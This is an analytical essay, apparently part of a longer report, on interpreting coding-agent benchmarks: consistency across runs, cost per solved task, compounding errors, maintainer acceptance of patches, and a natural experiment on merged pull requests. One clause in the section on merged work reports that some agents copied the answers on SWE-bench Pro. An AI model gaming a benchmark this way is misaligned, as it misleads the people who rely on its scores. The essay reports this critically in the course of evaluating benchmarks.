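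Both models earned full credit on all five attempts at four tasks. Opus 5.5 alone did so on five other tasks, and Astra alone on eleven. These counts are small enough that chance could explain the difference (exact McNemar test, p = 0.21). The standard deviations within a task are better evidence that Astra is more consistent, because they use the results on all 100 tasks. Counting Opus 5.5's 27 excluded attempts as failures would probably have made it look even less consistent.

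### Different tasks solved

The low correlation between the two models' task scores, 0.42, reflects very large differences on some tasks. On 14 of the 100 tasks, the models' average scores differ by at least 40 points, with Opus 5.5 scoring higher on eight and Astra on six. Luck cannot explain most of these differences, since the difference between two five-attempt averages on a typical task has a standard error of about 7 points.

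In the older SWE-bench Verified entries, by contrast, the stronger agent also solved nearly every task that the weaker one solved. The counts that Liu and colleagues published for the top two entries give a correlation of 0.78 between the two agents' results, even though each result is a single attempt, which makes it noisier. Part of the contrast probably comes from the choice of tasks, since ExpertCrowd-SWE has few of the easy tasks that all strong agents solve.

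A team could benefit from having both models if it knew in advance which one suited a task. It can't learn this from the published averages, so it would have to try both models on its own kinds of work.

### The price of a solved task

On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%. The Terminal-Bench team reports that Sol cost about 40% less and used about half as many tokens. A user could make five attempts with Sol for the price of three with Fable 5. If both models had a 34% chance of solving a task on each attempt, three attempts would solve it at least once 71% of the time, and five attempts would do so 87% of the time.

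The number of steps a model takes is a poor guide to how many tokens or how much time it uses. Sol took more steps than Fable 5 but used fewer tokens, because a single step can contain one short command or a long stretch of reasoning and code. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Opus 5.5 took almost five times as many steps as Astra but only about twice as much time. Within each model, the number of steps in an attempt was also only weakly correlated with its score, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.17.

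What a solved task costs also depends on the people who check the work. If an attempt costs $c$, checking it costs $r$, and a share $s$ of attempts pass, the average cost of a solved task is

$$\frac{c+r}{s}.$$

The next table applies this to three imaginary agents, first with free automatic checks and then with checks by an engineer whose time costs $50 per attempt.

| Agent | Free checking | $50 per check |
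|---|---|---|
| $10 per attempt, 34% pass rate | $29 | $176 |
| $6 per attempt, 34% pass rate | $18 | $165 |
| $10 per attempt, 36% pass rate | $28 | $167 |

A 40% discount is worth far more than two extra points of pass rate if checking is free, but only slightly more if an engineer has to check every attempt. A real two-point gain can therefore be valuable to a company whose main expense is review, although a benchmark of this size could not confirm it.

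Sol and Fable 5 were level only on version 3.0, however, since Fable 5 moved well ahead on version 4.0.

### Small differences per step

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). Raising its accuracy per step by half a point, to 99.5%, raises that rate by 24 points, to 61%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this arithmetic to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. If $p$ is the accuracy per step, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability $s$ is approximately

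$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If a single error fails the task and errors are independent, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can handle.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration.

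Even under these assumptions, some small leads remain small, because a score on a long benchmark already includes the accumulated errors. Suppose Astra's 57.9% and Claude Fable 5.1's 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 were exact, and all tasks were equally long and hard. On tasks three times as long, the scores would be 19.4% and 17.4%, still about two points apart. Astra could handle tasks only about 7% longer than Claude Fable 5.1 could with the same chance of success.

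A two-point gap would mean much more near the top of the scale. Agents that scored 98% and 96% on one set of tasks would score 82% and 66% on tasks ten times as long. This holds only if the remaining failures are the agents' own mistakes, and on a nearly saturated benchmark, some failures may come from faulty tests.

### Do errors really compound?

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a long series of simple steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired English words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Because the researchers supplied the plan and all the necessary facts, a model could fail only in carrying out the steps.

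Nearly all the models they tested this way got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on single turns also fell as the series went on, contrary to the first assumption. When the researchers inserted wrong answers earlier in the exchange, models made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

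In a second test, the models had to add up the numbers assigned to many words in one turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If errors were independent, the models would be about 99.99% and 99.95% accurate per step, a difference that a short test could not detect. However, adding numbers is much simpler than changing software, and both models are from 2025.

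Newer studies of agents conflict with the simple formula in different ways. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step averaged 58% in the first third of long attempts and 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. Assuming a constant error rate would therefore overestimate success on long tasks.

Wan and colleagues found the opposite. Their 19 models passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of chains of 20, excluding chains that no model passed. Multiplying the pass rates of the subtasks in each chain predicts only about 41%. But the chains were less demanding than 20 separate jobs. Few subtasks depended on earlier ones, and agents typically made only 14 calls in successful attempts. The models may have beaten the prediction partly because they could skip some of the work. In 77% of failed attempts, the agent reached the right final state in the web service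 and went wrong only in reporting the answer, which also does not fit a gradual build-up of errors.

Whether an agent notices its mistakes may matter more than how often it makes them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a mathematical model of an agent that makes an error on 3% of steps, where each uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ruining the task. The agent finishes 100 steps with no uncorrected errors 5% of the time if it never repairs them, 23% of the time if it has a 5% chance per step of repairing an error, and 73% of the time if that chance is 50%.

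*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also attributes long-run failure mainly to uncaught first errors, though it describes its evidence on recovery as only directional. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors as a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law, and finds that long attempts tend to go either well or very badly. Two agents with the same score on today's tasks could therefore differ greatly on longer ones, but nobody can calculate the difference from that score.

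### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A patch that passes a benchmark's tests may still be unusable. In open-source projects, developers propose changes as pull requests (PRs), and maintainers decide whether to merge them into the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines how often maintainers would accept agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks.

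METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, along with 47 of the original human patches, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The projects had already merged the human patches, so METR used them to measure how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. The reviewers accepted 68% of the human patches, and METR expressed every model's result as a percentage of that level.

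After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 points lower than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

The comparisons between models are more relevant to a small gap. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR judged GPT-5's code quality substantially worse. Claude Opus 4 passed nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed only three more than Opus 4, but its main improvement was in code quality, which a maintainer would notice and the pass count did not reflect. These comparisons rest on about 60 patches per model, so they are examples rather than reliable estimates.

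METR also found that acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. This is weak evidence because the standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points when METR includes only models that were the best at their release. Unlike human developers, the agents could not revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems.

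### Private code

Code inside companies differs from open-source code in other ways. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from private codebases licensed from other businesses. One task is to repair an invoicing service so that it charges each customer the right tax. To do this, an agent must understand several outside services and each business's own rules. Each of eight agents attempted every task eight times.

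Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of attempts, Astra in 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%. Astra's 17.6-point gain over Sol is similar to its gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The gain is probably too large to be run-to-run noise, so it is some evidence that the improvement extends to private code. Fable 5.1 ranks above Astra here and below it in OpenAI's launch table, but the 5-point gap here is only four attempts out of 80, equal to half the attempts at one task.

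Ten tasks are far too few to show which of the two is better for company work. Real-SWE also measures success with an automatic check, so it cannot show whether the companies' engineers would have accepted the code.

### From benchmark gains to merged work

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses an unplanned experiment to test whether a higher-scoring model leads to more accepted work. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive suspended access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. The directive forced everyone to switch at once, so the comparison does not depend on who chose which model.

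Hua followed the public GitHub pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The analysis compares the change in the Fable 5 users' results with the change in the control group's results over the same days. This removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of changes that affected everyone.

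The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also examined developers who switched models at five ordinary upgrades in 2026.

| Comparison | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rate with access to Fable 5 | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merge rate after five upgrades | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
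| Merged pull requests per week after upgrades | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |

For the upgrades where both models had SWE-bench Pro scores, the newer model scored 5 to 18 points higher. None of these upgrades significantly changed the merge rate.

The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. Before Fable 5's release, its future users already had 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week. If Fable 5 had led to half of the rest being merged in that time, the merge rate would have risen by less than four points, which is inside the interval. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own author, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge in this study therefore mostly shows that the developer was willing to keep the code. By contrast, Gorinova and colleagues cite a dataset of 456,000 agent-written pull requests in which acceptance rates were 35% to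 64%.

Developers with access to Fable 5 did not always use it. After the suspension, only 26.9% of the users' pull requests named the model. For a pull request that used it, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 8.0. A better model might also let a developer attempt harder changes or spend less time correcting the result, but the merge rate would not show either benefit. SWE-bench Pro is a poor measure of the difference between the models, because many of its tasks are faulty and some agents copied the answers.

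Still, the result fits a simple explanation of why a large benchmark gain can bring little improvement in practice. Benchmark makers choose tasks that current models often fail, while much everyday work may already be easy enough for the older model. In the week before the upgrades, 84% of the developers who switched had every pull request merged, so a more capable model could not raise the merge rate for those developers.

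Neither METR nor Hua shows that a benchmark gain between two releases predicts a gain in accepted work, but their studies aren't precise enough to rule it out. A company could run a better test by randomly assigning its own tasks to two agents and having engineers review the results without knowing which agent wrote them. It would need about 350 tasks per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 60% to 70%, and almost 1,500 per agent for a rise from 60% to 65%. It could probably detect a cost difference as large as the one between Sol and Fable 5 with far fewer tasks.
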